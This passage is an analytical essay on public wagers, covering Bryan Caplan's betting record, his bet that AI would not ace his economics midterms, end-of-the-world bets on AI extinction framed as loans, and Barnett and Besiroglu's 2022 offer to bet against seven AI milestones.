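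Caplan's explanation was looser than the original wording, and he could have lost the bet because of it. In March 2017, with Parliament's approval, the government formally notified the EU that Britain intended to leave. A reader had argued before the referendum that this notice should decide the bet, and it came close to the official announcement Caplan had said he would accept. He could have answered that it began a negotiated exit, not a unilateral one. But the original terms required a country to have officially withdrawn, and Britain remained a member until 31 January 2020. Nobody called in an arbiter. In *Steyn on Our EU Bet*, Caplan quotes Steyn conceding that Caplan had won the $100 "fair and square". Henderson had already paid.

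In *I Win My EU Bet*, Caplan (2020) admitted he had been lucky. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts call a narrow miss bad luck and a narrow win skill, and said he would not do the same. He also wrote that he had spent far too much of the previous two years checking betting odds and wondering whether he could save his perfect record.

If Britain had left the EU 31 days earlier, Caplan would have lost, even though he was right to doubt Steyn's claim that the EU would collapse. The bet replaced that claim with a forecast about a single departure, just as five metals had stood in for the planet's resources. This favoured Steyn, since one country can leave without the rest following.

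### What an unbroken record shows

If each of 23 bets were a coin toss, Caplan's chance of winning them all would be 1 in 2²³, or about 1 in 8.4 million, so his record is very unlikely to have come from even-odds bets. But he chooses his bets, and an unbroken record becomes much more likely as the chance of winning each bet rises.

| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning all 23 |
|---|---|
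| 50% | 1 in 8.4 million |
| 80% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 97% | 50% |

These figures hold only if the bets were independent, and several were not. Around 2010, Caplan had separate bets that American unemployment would fall and that inflation would stay low, and an ordinary recovery would win him both. Because such bets tend to win together, a perfect record was more likely than the table suggests.

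Andrew Gelman, in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, thinks Caplan wins through good judgement about "what pitches to swing at". He says people bring Caplan strong, unrealistic opinions, which Caplan turns into bets. Gelman compares him to a poker player who waits for an almost unbeatable hand, and adds that even 21 wins out of 23 would be impressive. One of Gelman's readers noted that someone had bet Caplan at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the 2016 Republican nomination, with fourteen candidates still in the race. If people took such bets mainly to make a point, as Noah Smith did with DeLong, Caplan's wins show less about his opponents' real beliefs than he would like.

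Scott Sumner, an economist who blogged alongside Caplan, defended the record on Econlib when Caplan had won all twenty of his bets. Sumner argued that millions of people invest in shares, so a few will beat the market for twenty years by luck, but very few public intellectuals make twenty bets and publish the results. He thought he would have taken Caplan's side in most of them and won about 16. At that 80% rate, his chance of winning all twenty would have been 1.2%. He thought several of the wins were difficult, such as the one on petrol, which Caplan might have lost without the American shale oil boom. The commentator Richard Hanania replied that Caplan picks his opponents, and that beating the silliest predictions online is less impressive than beating a market or a consensus of experts. Sumner agreed that a smart bettor would win all twenty far more often than one time in a million.

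Caplan answers the charge of selection in *What a Bet Shows* by comparing a betting record to a tennis ranking. He thinks a record is especially telling when the bettor has promised to bet on any public statement or retract it, because then his critics choose the bets. But the promise also lets the bettor refine or withdraw a claim. If he does that whenever he is only 60% sure, he will rarely lose, and his record will show that he is careful about what he asserts. Tennis players can't keep their ranking if they decline difficult opponents. As another of Gelman's readers complained, Caplan has apparently never published how many offers he has turned down.

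A bettor who never loses can earn less than one who takes more risks. A reader of Caplan's EU post remarked that 50 wins and 10 losses would be a much better record than 20 wins and no losses. At $100 a bet, it would have earned $4,000 instead of $2,000. Caplan did sometimes accept more risk than his critics acknowledge, as in his bet with Quiggin. Overall, his record is strong evidence that he can recognise exaggerated claims and weaker evidence that he can forecast events that well-informed people find uncertain.

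In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan attributes his success to two habits, and sums up his method as "numeracy and normalcy". He starts from base rates, meaning how often something has happened in the past, and treats the latest news as a distraction. Before betting Tyler Cowen that unemployment would fall below 5%, he looked at the figures back to 1948 and assumed that the future would resemble them. He also looks for people who present hyperbole as literal truth, and rushes to offer them a bet.

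The method has probably failed once outside AI. In 2014 Caplan bet the economist Yoram Bauman that the average global temperature in 2015–2029 would be at most 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. Bauman gave him odds of 3:1. In *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026), published on his site Stand-Up Economist, Bauman reports that the first eleven years averaged 0.33°C above that threshold. Caplan can win only if the last four years average about 1.24°C colder than those eleven.

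### The exam bet

In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm exam from his autumn 2022 labour economics course. Alex Tabarrok had told him that AI could already beat most of their students. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, and Caplan took this as a sign that enthusiasts were showing off only the best results. Barnett, who studied trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI, thought a D was remarkable progress and challenged him to a bet.

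Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029 he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI may take each exam only once, and Caplan will mark its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six exams, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist they both accept, who can replace the exam with an earlier one. If the adjudicator excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

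Barnett prepaid his $500, and if he wins, he presumably gets it back with Caplan's $500 on top. In an index fund earning 7% a year, his $500 would grow to about $750 in six years, so he needs roughly a 75% chance of winning $1,000 to match that. Caplan can invest the $500 in the meantime, which lowers the chance of winning he needs to break even from 50% to about 25%. Barnett also takes most of the risk of non-payment, since Caplan's heirs keep the money if either man dies or can't carry out the terms.

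OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and a reader, Collin Gray, used it to retake the exam. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He had expected AI to get a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. With a 50% chance of an A on each exam, an AI would get at least five As on six exams only 11% of the time (7/64), so the bet had looked very good to him.

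Barnett had marked a separate set of GPT-4's answers and given it 66. Caplan, who had $500 to lose, gave the higher mark, which is reassuring because the bet's main weakness is that he was both bettor and marker. Some readers still disliked his marking. For instance, he took off points when GPT-4 wrote that a universal basic income "might not" be the best use of charitable money, because he wanted a firmer no. Getting an A on these exams therefore partly requires an AI to guess what Caplan thinks.

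Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen the exam and his answers during training, so he gave it the first midterm from a new course, for which no earlier exams existed. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), he reported that it had scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. This result was better evidence than the first, because memorised answers could not have helped. Caplan called GPT-4 "the real deal" and compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

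He did not concede, however. In March 2023 he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, about the chance he would have if an AI got an A on nine exams in ten. He added that inflation was reducing the value of what he would have to repay. Unlike Seides, Caplan gains something by waiting, because he holds his opponent's money. He also remembers the EU bet, which he won after friends advised him to concede in 2016.

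As of October 2026, Caplan does not seem to have formally conceded, and his official record still has no losses. Metaculus said in March 2024 that he had yet to lose a bet, and no later total appears to be public. In 2020, Metaculus opened the question *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?*, and at one point its forecasters' median date was January 2025. In a copy of a Manifold page from early 2025, traders gave him a 7% chance of winning the exam bet.

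The official count overstates Caplan's success, because his probable losses don't count until 2029 or later, while some wins counted at once. Cowen had to pay as soon as unemployment fell below 5%, but Caplan would not have owed him anything until 2033. If Caplan loses both the exam bet and the climate bet, and nothing else changes, he will have won 24 out of 26, or 92%. That is about what one would expect from someone who bets when he is 90–95% sure.

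### Why base rates failed on AI

A few losses are normal for a method that works 92% of the time. But Caplan lost confidence in this bet within three months of making it, which suggests flawed reasoning as well as bad luck.

Caplan had started from a base rate of "at least 95%" for new technologies falling far short of what was promised. That was a reasonable base rate for whether AI would transform the economy, but Barnett had bet that it would pass some exams, which a technology can do and still disappoint investors. One of Caplan's readers doubted that anyone would design an AI to pass exams, since that has little economic value, but GPT-4 did well on them without any special preparation for Caplan's courses.

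Base rates also work best for things that move up and down around a stable level. American unemployment had done that since 1948, and high petrol prices had tended to fall back after a few years. AI ability had no such level. Barnett pointed out that ten years earlier a computer could rarely produce a coherent answer to an economics question. Caplan saw the D as a measure of how good AI was, while Barnett saw it as the latest point on a rising line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Caplan's reaction to being unimpressed by a horse that plays chess because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan seems to have made a similar mistake about temperature, which had been rising for decades. But Barnett could not tell from the trend how soon the A would come, and even after GPT-4's first result he was not sure it was good enough to win the bet.

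Caplan's other habit, looking for hyperbole, did not help him here. He thought enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria, and some of it may have been, but his challenger was a specialist with a modest and precise claim. Steyn, by contrast, had been a commentator predicting a collapse. Being good at spotting exaggeration gives a bettor no special advantage against someone who knows the subject better and isn't exaggerating.

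Another reader made the most serious criticism when Caplan announced the bet, arguing that someone who relies on this base rate will always predict that a new technology will fail. Such a person will be right more than 95% of the time but will miss every technology that changes the world until it is obvious to everyone. This is a good way to win bets, because each loss costs no more than a win brings in, but a poor way to prepare for the future, where one missed transformation could matter more than all the correct dismissals together.

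Caplan has changed his views on AI more than his practice of betting on them. In 2026 he wrote that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. But he still scoffs at the idea that it will cause human extinction, and has bet against it with both Yudkowsky and Colbourn. He has also bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, about AI and economic growth, this time at uneven odds.

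## Bets on the end of the world

Caplan's two bets about human extinction have a problem that none of his others had. Someone who bets that humanity will die out by a certain date can't collect if he is right, because nobody will be left to pay him. Under ordinary terms he could only lose money, so he would refuse the bet at any odds, however sure he was, and nobody could infer his belief from his refusal.

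In an end-of-the-world bet, the optimist, who expects people to survive, pays the pessimist at the start, because nobody could collect after extinction. If humanity dies out, the pessimist has had the use of the money. If people are still alive on the agreed date, the pessimist repays a larger sum. The bet is in effect a loan that extinction cancels, so both sides can judge the terms as a borrower and a lender would.

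Say the pessimist receives *A* now and owes *R*, adjusted for inflation, in *T* years, and puts the chance of extinction before then at *p*. If the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is *r*, the debt costs him *R* / (1 + *r*)^*T* in today's money, because he could set that amount aside and let it grow. He pays only if people survive, so he gains on average when

*A* > (1 − *p*) × *R* / (1 + *r*)^*T*,

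which means that *p* must be greater than 1 − *A* × (1 + *r*)^*T* / *R*.

If someone betting on extinction receives $100 now and owes $200 almost immediately if the world survives, he breaks even at a 50% chance of extinction. A longer wait before repayment lowers that figure, because a long loan at low interest is worth having even for someone who expects to survive.

### Yudkowsky's bets of 2008 and 2012

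In Yudkowsky's first bet of this kind, a user called Unknown paid him $10 in 2008, according to the registry that LessWrong shares with the Alignment Forum. Yudkowsky owes Unknown $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without any attention to "Friendliness" and the world does not end. Friendliness was his word for designing an AI to be good for humanity.

Yudkowsky breaks even at a 1% chance of having to pay (10/1,000), ignoring interest, or about 1.5% with 2% interest over twenty years. Because he also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds such a machine, the bet shows that he thought it very unlikely that people would build a superintelligence carelessly and survive, not that he thought extinction 99% likely. Unknown only had to think the chance of building one carelessly and surviving was more than 1%. The bet has no deadline, and its condition is hard to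 meet, since a developer who gave safety even slight attention would arguably fall outside it. So Yudkowsky may never have to pay, even if superintelligence arrives and everyone lives.

In 2012 a user called MixedNuts gave Yudkowsky $100, in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, if MixedNuts wins their bet in 2112. MixedNuts wins if by then the Earth still exists in its current form, most people are not living as computer copies, and disease, old age, work and natural birth all persist. Yudkowsky wins if AI kills everyone, but also if medicine abolishes ageing. At 2% interest, $100 would grow to about $724 in a century, so he comes out ahead even if he is certain to lose. He told MixedNuts this, calculated that the bet would return at most 0.7% a year, and offered to cancel it, but MixedNuts paid anyway. Yudkowsky may keep the money if he dies. Otherwise, if he loses, he owes the $200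 once both of them are available, for example after being frozen and thawed. Anybody should take a loan on those terms, so his acceptance is no evidence of what he thinks will happen by 2112.

### Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017

The best-known end-of-the-world bet is much closer to a real test. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal and then announced the bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Econlib, January 2017), which reproduces the terms Yudkowsky wrote. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by midnight GMT at the start of 1 January 2030.

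Most of the clauses define the end of the world. Caplan wins outright if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. Yudkowsky wins if none are left and an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) that no human controls is diverting most of humanity's "cosmic endowment" to things of little humane value. By "cosmic endowment" he means all the resources in the universe that people might one day have used. A third party whom both men accept would decide an ambiguous case, giving most weight to the endowment.

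Yudkowsky also covered some unusual cases. Caplan wins if a person deliberately ends the world with an AGI under his control, but not if someone merely builds an AGI and releases it. The world has not ended if people seem to be walking around and nobody definitely knows of an AGI at work, and neither man can argue that everyone is living in a simulation or that an AGI is deceiving them. If Caplan dies, his heirs can collect the debt. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir owes it if that person inherits more than $200 of value from him. If the official price index disappears or becomes unreliable, the two will agree on another.

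The clause about causes hardly affects who pays. Caplan said he would have taken the same odds on the world ending for any reason, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases. The clause about survivors matters more. If an AI took control of the planet and left a few thousand people alive, Yudkowsky would still owe $200, even though he would have lost nearly everything he says he cares about. The bet concerns only the chance that nobody is left by 2030. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will kill everyone, but expects it in the 2040s, should turn it down.

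At 2% interest, $100 grows to about $129 in thirteen years. That is about 65% of what Yudkowsky owes, so he gains on average only if he puts the chance of extinction by 2030 above about 35%, which is equivalent to a constant risk of about 3.3% a year.

Caplan describes his side as primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5% a year, because at that rate he could double his $100 in thirteen years without the bet. He thought rates that high very unlikely, though far more likely than the end of the world. His description is fair for a lender who rules out extinction and trusts the borrower to pay, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky's side, where the chance of extinction is the main consideration.

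The bet is harder to interpret as evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs. He made Caplan include in the announcement that he strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed, and that he was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to prevent it. The remark is partly a joke about Caplan's perfect betting record. But someone willing to pay $100 for the joke and the publicity could have accepted the bet while believing the chance of extinction was only 20%, so the 35% is a weak lower limit on Yudkowsky's own estimate.

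### Grilo and Colbourn, 2024

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the agreement for a bet a hundred times as large. Vasco Grilo had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause. He wanted to win money for animal welfare from someone very worried about AI, and thought of Colbourn, who had told him that AGI was 0–5 years away and would bring doom with a probability of about 90%. Grilo guessed that the annual risk of extinction over the next ten years was 1 in 10 million.

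Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation of his choice, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for the rise in American consumer prices since April 2024. The bet has no clause about AI, so extinction from any cause would cancel the debt, as Caplan would have preferred.

Grilo keeps his savings in a fund of global shares, and expects 5% a year from it after inflation because shares returned that much on average from 1900 to 2022. Over the 3.67 years of the bet, €10,000 would have become about €12,000. Since the bet pays €20,000, he needs at least a 60% chance of full repayment (12/20) to do better than the fund. He expected to receive 90% of the €20,000 on average and concluded that the bet would add $8,720 to his donations. That figure subtracts the €10,000 he paid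 instead of the €12,000 it would have become, so the gain is about $6,500 in 2028, which is still a very good return if Colbourn pays.

At 2% interest, Colbourn breaks even if the chance of extinction is about 46%. His original forecast seems much higher, close to 90% within about five years. But when readers questioned the bet, he put humanity's chance of surviving past five years at about 50%, and elsewhere in the discussion he called the world "maybe 60% doomed". Grilo reported that Colbourn's median date for extinction fell slightly after January 2028. That puts his chance of extinction by January 2028 at just under 50%, which made the bet close to fair by his own estimate. Having to agree on a date had led him to a more careful estimate than his original forecast, which is the kind of clarity Tabarrok hoped betting would bring.

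### Caplan and Colbourn, 2026

Caplan wrote that by 2026 none of Yudkowsky's legions of disciples had tried to make the same bet. Colbourn then accepted it. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

Caplan called this a much better deal, because he would double his money in less than four years. By his reading of the first bet, this one is a bet that real interest rates stay below about 19% a year. For Colbourn, the break-even chance of extinction rises to about 46% within four years, or about 14% a year, more than four times the annual figure in 2017.

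| Pessimist and optimist | Paid at the start | Due if people survive | Years | Pessimist's break-even chance of winning, at 2% interest | Chance of repayment the optimist needs to match shares at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and MixedNuts (2012) | $100 | $200 | 100 | none needed | impossible |
| Yudkowsky and Caplan (2017) | $100 | $200 | 13 | 35% | 94% |
| Colbourn and Grilo (2024) | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 46% | 60% |
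| Colbourn and Caplan (2026) | $250 | $500 | just under 4 | 46% | 61% |

Caplan argued that after such rapid progress in AI, pessimists should think his defeat "even more foreseeable" than in 2017. Most of them probably do think extinction by any given date is more likely than they used to. But the price of the bet also rose, and it is now good only for people whose estimate of the yearly risk has more than quadrupled. A pessimist who moved from 4% a year to 8% would have accepted in 2017 and should refuse now. As of October 2026, no repayment has fallen due. The first, from Colbourn to Grilo, is due in January 2028.

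### Spending the money and paying it back

The arithmetic works only if the pessimist benefits from the money before the end, and critics doubt that he can. He gets nothing out of the money by keeping it, but may be unable to repay if he spends it. To be certain of repaying Grilo, Colbourn would have had to set aside about €18,600 on the day PauseAI received €10,000. If the world then ended in 2027, he could have done better by donating his own money. Yudkowsky made this objection to Colbourn, despite his own bet with Caplan, and several of Grilo's readers agreed.

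Colbourn replied that he expected to see some of the locked-up money again, because he thought survival about as likely as not. He also wanted the money for PauseAI rather than to enjoy in the last few years. He thinks a given sum does far more good there now than double the sum would in 2028, and that any repayment would be worth it if the money helped prevent extinction. But he could have done the same good by donating his own money. The bet improves on a donation only if he repays the debt from later income or profits, and he expected his investments, which include start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double if people survived. One reader argued that somebody in that position is betting on high returns to capital rather than on doom.

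If the pessimist plans to repay out of later income, the bet is an unsecured loan, and the optimist has to worry about default. A reader who was considering such bets thought that nobody could sensibly accept a pessimist's promise. Someone who believes the world will end in under four years has little reason to fear a couple of years with a damaged reputation, and an altruist might feel obliged to spend everything on preventing the disaster. The more sincere the pessimist, the less reason he has to save for the repayment. Colbourn answered that he would not behave like that even if he put the chance of doom at 90%, since people "burning the commons for short term gain" had caused the danger. Grilo expected the world to look much the same in 2027, so he thought Colbourn would be no more alarmed than before and would pay.

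Grilo's answer is the better one, because by the time a pessimist has to pay, his forecast will have proved wrong. It works less well for large sums. Colbourn said he would bet up to $250,000 and could sell a rental house to cover it, and readers offered him bets of up to six figures. But they could not find a good way to guarantee payment. Colbourn had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably not be enforceable, escrow would tie up the money, and a cryptocurrency contract would need far more collateral than the debt in case prices fell. He preferred to rely on his reputation, which he valued more than the stakes, but accepted that strangers might not trust it.

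### The cheaper loan

If the bet is a loan, a pessimist should compare it with other loans. Zach Stein-Perlman, another reader, told Colbourn that he could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000 in four years. Extinction would cancel a bank loan too. Colbourn had tried to get a mortgage but had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, though he feared that the rate might go above 15%. By January 2028 he would have owed about €14,200 at 10% or €16,700 at 15%, compared with the €20,000 plus inflation he would owe Grilo. Borrowing against his cryptocurrency was therefore cheaper than the bet at either rate, if the collateral held its value.

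Colbourn did not really dispute this. He said the main point was to back his beliefs with money and get people to take AI risk seriously. He had offered a similar bet on X for about a year, hoping that someone who wanted AI developed as fast as possible would accept. He thought a smaller bet would have had less impact because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made one.

One critic thought it slightly bad to make a losing bet for publicity and present it as a statement of belief. He compared it to the investor Balaji Srinivasan's bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, which Srinivasan conceded. If people know that some bettors mainly want attention, they learn less from every bet. The criticism is fair, but a stake can still be some evidence of belief when the bettor also wants publicity. Colbourn agreed to pay perhaps €5,000 more than a loan would have cost him, and someone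 who privately thought extinction very unlikely would have had to value the publicity at nearly the whole repayment. The $100 and $250 stakes are too small to support even that inference, because either of Caplan's opponents could have made the bet for the sake of a blog post.

### Why pessimists do not borrow heavily

Caplan wrote in 2026 that he had never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his final years, and that doomers obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This extends the argument about Cowen's portfolios to a belief that should affect every financial decision a person makes.

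Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) collected some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner, as part of an argument about interest rates. After a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less, though Chow and his co-authors consider that research weak.

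But a reason to save less is not always a reason to borrow massively. Suppose Dana earns $50,000 a year and can borrow at 10% a year after inflation. She considers only the next eight years, and would borrow during the first four and repay during the last four, unless humanity died out in between. Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she is spending twice as much, a common assumption in economics. If she puts the chance of extinction at 20%, she should not borrow at all, because each dollar would cost her $1.46 later and she would have an 80% chance of having to repay it. At 50%, she should borrow about $24,000, or half a year's pay. Even if she could borrow at 2%, as some homeowners can, the best amount at that chance of extinction would be about $57,000. She would borrow more if she could spread the repayments over a whole career, but she would still have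 a 50% chance of having to repay the debt.

Caplan is right that a person who is half convinced of extinction by 2030 should be living differently, and some of Grilo's readers recommended this kind of borrowing. But he is wrong that anyone who takes the danger seriously would borrow massively. A 10% or 20% chance of extinction is terrible for the world, but it makes very little difference to whether a loan at ordinary rates is a good idea. Pessimists may also prefer to spend money on preventing the disaster rather than on enjoying themselves.

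### Market interest rates

The same reasoning applies to everyone at once. If investors in general expected to die soon, they would have little reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer more to get hold of their money. Chow and his co-authors argue that investors who expected AI to make everyone rich would also save less, because they would want to spend some of their future wealth now. The standard formula in economics is

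*r* = *ρ* + *γ* × *g*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate, *γ* measures how much people want to even out their spending over time, and *ρ* is how heavily they discount the future, which includes the chance that they won't be there. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% takes the interest rate from 3% to 31%. For extinction, they imagine a borrower who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year. She would borrow $10 now even if she had to repay nearly $20, which is an end-of-the-world bet with the whole market as the optimist.

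They put a published set of AI forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra into a fuller model, assuming a 15% chance that transformative AI kills everyone and an 85% chance that it raises growth to 30% a year. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without such AI. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to the rate. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of such AI within ten years.

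The rate has risen since. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put it at 2.75% at the end of March 2026. He said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms, and attributed the rise mostly to central banks fighting inflation. If most investors shared the belief at which Yudkowsky breaks even in the 2017 bet, a risk of about 3.3% a year, the rate should be more than three points higher than it would otherwise be.

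Anyone who thinks the market is wrong could bet against it. Chow and his co-authors suggest selling long-term government bonds short, since bond prices fall when interest rates rise. They mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written that he held such a position. A three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of one fund of long-dated bonds by about 60%. But a short seller profits only if other investors become alarmed before the end, which wouldn't happen if extinction came overnight. Borrowing avoids this problem, though the pessimist then faces Colbourn's difficulty with lenders. Critics add that one alarmed investor can't spend enough to move the rate, so the rate may reflect the opinions of people who have hardly considered the matter.

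A more awkward result for the theory came from bond prices. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi examined American government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the interest rates that bond prices imply, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier. In the simplest model, the average release corresponds either to slightly slower expected growth or to a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or a world without scarcity. It would be strange if news of faster AI progress had made investors less worried that AI would cause extinction.

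Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations and say that their data can't decide between them. One comes from the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi summarise the idea by saying that if the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, everybody else may want safe bonds more than before. Fear of a disaster that people expect to survive would also lower rates, because they would save as a precaution.

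Low interest rates are therefore poor evidence against an AI boom. They are better evidence that investors do not expect extinction. Expecting extinction should raise rates, since a dead lender has no use for a bond however wealth is distributed, though fear of lesser disasters could hide some of that rise. In either case, rates reflect what investors believe as a group, not whether a particular pessimist is sincere.

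### Betting on earlier signs

Several people have proposed bets that would pay out before any catastrophe. The blog Strange Loop Canon took up Cowen's question of why pessimists do not trade on their beliefs. Many answer that they got rich by buying shares in Nvidia, the chip maker, but that bet depended only on AI becoming important, not on it becoming deadly. The blog suggests betting on what would happen as other people adopted the pessimists' view, such as wilder swings in share prices, crashes in particular industries and higher interest rates. It also invents financial instruments that a bank might sell to a rich pessimist, including an "AI Collapse Linked Note" and a swap that takes regular premiums and pays out after a catastrophe.

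These bets require the pessimist to say how things will go wrong, and roughly when. He can also lose everything before market prices reflect his view. And if he expects everyone to die without any visible warning, he has nothing to bet on. The blog's writer at first thought Yudkowsky was wrong about this but came to agree with him.

Another proposal is to bet that governments will adopt protective policies, such as a moratorium on new data centres or an agreement between the United States and China. The pessimist would then win money mostly in futures where he is alive to spend it. Suppose he thinks a moratorium has a 20% chance of passing, and that he has a 90% chance of surviving if it passes and 50% if it doesn't. He risks $20 to win $80, which is a fair bet at 20%. Counting only the outcomes in which he survives, he gains $6.40 on average (0.2 × 0.9 × 80 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 20). He would still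 take the bet if he thought the moratorium only 13% likely.

This solves the problem of collecting, but it makes the bet less informative. An observer would infer that he put the chance of a moratorium at 20% or more, and a market full of such bettors would overstate it. Carla's insurance against inflation creates the same distortion. Other people have offered to bet on proxies for loss of control, such as a rogue AI operating independently by 2030, cults governed by AI by 2035, or a yearly death rate from AI above 0.001 per 100,000 people by 2050. These bets are easier to settle, and a pessimist who expects a gradual disaster should be willing to take something like them. But a single cult could decide one of them without making extinction noticeably more likely, just as the fall in tungsten's price didn't settle how many people the planet can feed.

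## Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 offer to people who expected AGI soon

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett offered to bet against rapid AI progress, nine months before he bet Caplan that AI would pass Caplan's midterms. He chose events he expected to happen long before any catastrophe, so that the winner could still collect.

*It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* was a LessWrong user's reaction to a single week's research papers. The user saw a more than 30% chance that AI systems were three to seven years from becoming extremely dangerous, and wanted the leaders of the effective altruism movement to raise the alarm and persuade AI experts to support limits on computing power. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both studied trends in AI, thought the estimate much too high and feared that it would push those leaders into acting hastily. On 9 April 2022 they responded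 with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offering to bet up to $1,000. The next day the user retracted the call for an alarm as rash, but stood by the forecast.

### The seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven things that AI might achieve and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of them would happen by 1 January 2026. Alternatively, they would bet at 3:1 odds, risking $1 to win $3, that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2030. They therefore needed a 50% chance of winning to break even on the 2026 bet, but only 25% on the 2030 bet.

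| Milestone | Threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice tests of knowledge | Over 80% on every one of the tests | A high overall average is not enough |
| MATH, a set of school competition problems | Over 90% | No calculator and no running of code |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | Over 80% on the competition-level problems | One program per problem, which must pass every test case |
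| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Gold medal | Criteria written by Paul Christiano; questions clearly not in the training data |
| Size of a training run | Over 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or computing worth $1 billion | For a single model, at the cheapest large cloud provider's prices, in 2022 dollars; self-driving excluded |
| Dishwashing robot | Loads an ordinary dishwasher, unloads it and stacks the dishes in a cabinet | Under 120% of the time a person takes; errors in under 1% of tests |
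| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Figures from Tesla, including mistakes that a human driver prevented |

They also excluded any result that broke a benchmark's own rules or came from a model that had trained on the test questions.

Some of these conditions relied on people outside the bet. If the two sides disagreed about a robot, they would email the first author of the paper or video to ask whether the machine qualified, in effect making its developer the judge. The Tesla milestone could fail just because Tesla did not publish the right statistic. One reader asked why a car from Tesla's rival Waymo should not count. Another imagined a machine of vibrating trays, rubber cones and a vertical wind tunnel that put the dishes away with almost no intelligence.

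### Repeated two-year contracts

People have less reason to care about a bet that will not pay out for years, so Barnett and Besiroglu let their opponents choose a series of two-year contracts instead. Besiroglu had described the procedure two weeks earlier in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), using five-year periods.

The two bettors first agree on odds. At the end of each period, both privately send their current probabilities to a trusted intermediary, who announces them at the same time. Either bettor may then leave, and they settle according to how far the average of their two probabilities has moved from the starting probability. Suppose each side stakes $500 at even odds, meaning an agreed 50% chance of Barnett's side winning. After two years, he reports 30% and his opponent reports 10%. The average has fallen 30 points to 20%, so if either leaves, Barnett pays 30% of the $1,000 pot, or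 $300.

If Barnett believed 30%, he would be tempted to report 60% and pay less. To discourage this, each bettor must accept further bets from the other, on either side, at the probability he has just reported. Barnett's opponent could then make him bet again at 60%, and Barnett would expect to lose. Ramsey and de Finetti's experiment discouraged Mr B from lying in the same way. The further bets have to be fairly large, or a bettor could gain more on the original bet by lying than he would lose on the new one.

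The procedure lets two people leave a bet early, as traders in Hanson's markets can. It also gives some of the payment sooner to a person who expects money to be worthless in a few years. But a commenter called Dagon doubted that the two probabilities would converge on the truth when neither bettor could test the claim in the meantime, and thought they would do better to find short-term events they disagreed about.

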